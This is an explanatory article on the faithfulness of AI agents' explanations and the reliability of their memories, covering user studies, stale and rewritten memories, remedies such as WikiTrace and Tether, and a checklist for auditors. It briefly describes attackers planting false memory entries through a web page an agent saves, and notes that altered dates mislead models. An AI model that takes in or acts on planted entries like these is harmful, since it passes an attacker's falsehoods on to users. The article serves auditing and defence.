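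| Explanation | Goals identified | Understanding, as rated out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in the agent's training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence about its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting what influenced its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People rated the sentence about the next action almost as highly as the video, but their answers based on it were little better than chance. When they felt very confident about one of those answers, they were right only 20.8% of the time. The explanation that came second in accuracy received the lowest rating for understanding.

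The video's success is encouraging for explanations that draw on an agent's training history, but the video worked by showing more of the agent's behaviour. A viewer who sees Ms. Pacman chase ghosts can guess the goal without learning how the agent chooses a move.

Ratings and performance sometimes agree. In the 2025 paper *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, participants had to work out why an agent was having difficulty. When an essential object had moved, 86% of participants with explanations identified the cause, compared with 33% of those without. When a non-essential object was missing, which was a harder case, the figures were 27% and 3%. Participants with explanations were also more satisfied.

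*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar benefit on questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. Participants got 72.5% right with a language model's explanations and 48.5% when they saw only its answers, and they rated the explanations highly. The explanations may have helped more than in Palod and colleagues' study because an LSAT question, unlike that study's science questions, contains most of what a reader needs to check an argument. Even so, participants corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes.

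Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend testing whether people can predict an agent's next action, its goal, or what change in the situation would alter its choice. Results on such tests can differ from ratings of the explanations. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, had language models run what-if simulations before explaining how a car drove. With GPT-4.1, the simulations raised goal-prediction accuracy from 59% to 73%, while the preference score fell from 2.86 to 2.50 out of 5. Another language model made both the predictions and the ratings, so people might respond differently.

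Prediction tests measure whether an explanation is useful, which matters more to most users than whether they like it. But an explanation can be useful or well liked without being faithful.

### A memory that appears only on request

People can also be misled when they judge an agent's memory by asking what it remembers. The benchmark *Keep It InMind* (2026) stores a fact, such as a user's nut allergy, and tests the agent after 38 further sessions. Most of the memory systems recalled the fact almost perfectly when asked for it directly. But when a request depended on the fact without mentioning it, the fact reached the model in only 0.8% to 12.0% of runs, depending on the memory system and search method.

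One system recalled a tree-nut allergy when asked, then recommended macarons, which contain almonds. A user who had asked about the allergy beforehand would have had good reason to trust the agent, but that trust would have been misplaced. Similarly, an agent that can produce a memory when asked to explain a decision may not have recalled it when making the decision.

LeMaitre and colleagues make a limited claim about trust in their hypergraph agent. They write that building transparent agents "should be the first step" towards more trustworthy models, and leave the philosophical question of what trustworthiness involves to other experts. The claim is reasonable, because a readable memory gives people something to check. But Kaur and colleagues' participants had accurate charts and mostly failed to check them. A customer who can follow every step of the simulated technician's decision also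 needs to know whether the motherboard is really damaged.

### Memories that are out of date

A stored fact may be correct when an agent saves it and wrong when the agent uses it. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested this with four Qwen3 models on 300 simple scenarios, such as booking a meeting room. In half of them, the model needed the stored fact and had no other source for it. Unsurprisingly, the models acted on outdated facts 92% to 100% of the time, because nothing in the input indicated that anything had changed. If the models had explained these actions by citing the stored facts, the explanations would nearly always have been faithful, even though the facts were wrong.

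In the other half, the input also contained the correct current value from an authoritative source. The table shows how often each model followed the outdated note instead.

| Model size (parameters) | Plain outdated note | Note altered to seem as current as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 0% | 93% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 100% |

The larger models ignored the plain note but were more easily misled by the altered one, seemingly mainly because they gave more weight to dates. Their reliance on the note jumped as soon as its false date was one day later than the correct value's date. Reading the evidence better doesn't help if the evidence has the wrong date. All four models are small by current standards, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

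A record can also become misleading without any false date or contradictory fact. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, give the example of an agent that checks a software library and records that it passed. Much later, the user mentions that a signing key is no longer valid, without naming the library. The library would now fail the check because it uses a model signed with that key, but the agent's record doesn't mention the key.

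In simulated conversations of this kind, an agent with a memory of separate facts published 62% of the items with such a hidden problem. When the retrieved text contained nothing about the source of the problem and the agent decided from memory alone, it published 645 of 657 items. It could truthfully explain each decision by saying the item had passed its check.

### Memories that get worse with rewriting

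Many agents repeatedly rewrite their memories to turn experience into general lessons. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested this practice in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), using 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could always solve without a memory. The model wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised its memory after every puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only ten of the 19.

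When the model instead summarized all the solutions together, it still solved all 19. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the damage came from the repeated rewriting. The researchers found that models grouped unrelated puzzles together, left out the conditions under which a lesson applied, or drew lessons that fitted only the examples they had seen.

More capable agents had similar trouble when they controlled their own memories. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved in a longer test.

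| Model | No memory | Best result with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Every model improved at first and then got worse, and only Claude Sonnet 5 finished with a better score than it had without a memory. An agent that explains a mistake by citing one of these rewritten lessons may describe its reason correctly. But if it adds that the lesson comes from experience, that is only partly true, because the experience may have supported a narrower or different rule.

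### True memories in the wrong place

True memories can also cause mistakes. In the analysis by Lee and colleagues, a language model attributed 52% of the failures to a memory item that the agent had followed. In 70 of these 184 cases, the item was wrong. In 41 it was valid but didn't apply to the task, in 45 the agent misused it, and in 28 a better item was available. If these judgements are right, an auditor who checked only whether each entry was true would miss the problem in the other 114 cases.

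Attackers can also plant false entries in an agent's memory, for instance through a web page that the agent reads and saves, as the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes. An agent that faithfully cites such an entry then repeats the attacker's falsehood as its reason.

### What the remedies improve and what they cost

One remedy is to link each lesson to its evidence. WikiTrace, Lee and colleagues' system, links every lesson to a summary of the run it came from, and then to the full record. The agent has instructions to open these sources when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run.

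An agent with WikiTrace averaged 90.2 over eight test suites. An agent with the same lessons, but without the sources or the instruction to consult them, averaged 87.0, and one with no memory averaged 79.5. The failure rate on tasks the agent normally solved without memory fell from 6.5% to 4.5%, and failures attributed to wrong or inapplicable lessons fell from 26 to 13.

WikiTrace has to store every run, and the agent has to spend time reading them. In the simulated text worlds, the agent opened a source in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. WikiTrace also never edits or deletes a lesson, so contradictory lessons can build up. An auditor can follow the links from a lesson to its origin, but the lesson depends on a model's interpretation of why the run succeeded or failed, which may be mistaken.

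Wang and colleagues developed Tether for conclusions that depend on other facts. When the agent records that a library has passed, Tether also stores the exact versions of everything the result depends on. If any of them later fails, Tether marks the result as unsettled, and the agent has to check again. Tether reduced the publication of items with hidden problems from 62% to 0.3%, with 37% fewer checks than verifying everything. Cancelling all past results after any failure was equally safe but required 32% more checks than Tether.

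Tether works only if the model that writes the memory identifies the dependencies. When users mentioned dependencies in a different session from the check, the agent published 9.4% to 22.1% of the items that had hidden problems. Weaker models also missed more dependencies. Once a component has a newer version, Tether requests a new check each time someone wants to publish an item that uses the old one, even if the old version still passes.

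Tether also hides the links from the agent. The agent sees that a result is unsettled but not why, so it can't explain the change, though an auditor with access to the store can follow the links. Showing the agent the links instead of withdrawing the results was less safe.

A simpler remedy for the damage from rewriting is to keep the original episodes. Zhang and colleagues let some agents choose whether to keep, delete or summarize each episode. These agents mostly kept the originals, and were twice as accurate as agents that had to summarize in every round. Agents that couldn't write summaries did about as well as those that could choose. Keeping the originals also preserves the evidence an auditor would need. But the store grows without limit, and raw episodes are harder to combine and apply to new problems, so Zhang and colleagues don't consider this a permanent solution.

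Hu and Ramachandran tried two remedies for outdated entries. Adding metadata improved the accuracy of all four models, especially the larger two. Resolving conflicts between entries before the model read the memory brought all four close to perfect accuracy. But if that step keeps the wrong entry, the agent may never see the right one.

### What an auditor should ask

Suppose an agent publishes a faulty library and explains its decision by citing a record that the library had passed its check. An auditor should first find out whether the agent published the library because of this record, and then whether the record was a good reason to publish it.

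1. Did the record reach the agent before it acted? The auditor needs the log of what the program retrieved for that request. It isn't enough that the agent can recall the record now.
2. Does the agent act differently without it? Someone should repeat the request several times with the record removed or reversed. If the agent still publishes the library every time, it may not have needed the record, although it could have had the same information from another source.
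3. Where did the record come from? It might be the direct output of the checking tool, a model's summary, or text from a website that anyone can edit.
4. Has anything changed the record since? If a model has merged or rewritten it, the auditor should compare it with the earlier versions and the original run.
5. Was it still true when the agent used it? This means checking the date against an independent source, and checking everything the result depended on, including the signing key.
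6. Did it apply to this case? A record that version 2 passed is no reason to publish version 3.
7. Can the people who review these explanations recognize a bad one? The organization can mix in some explanations that it knows to be false and count how many the reviewers catch. Asking reviewers how clear or convincing they find the explanations won't answer this.
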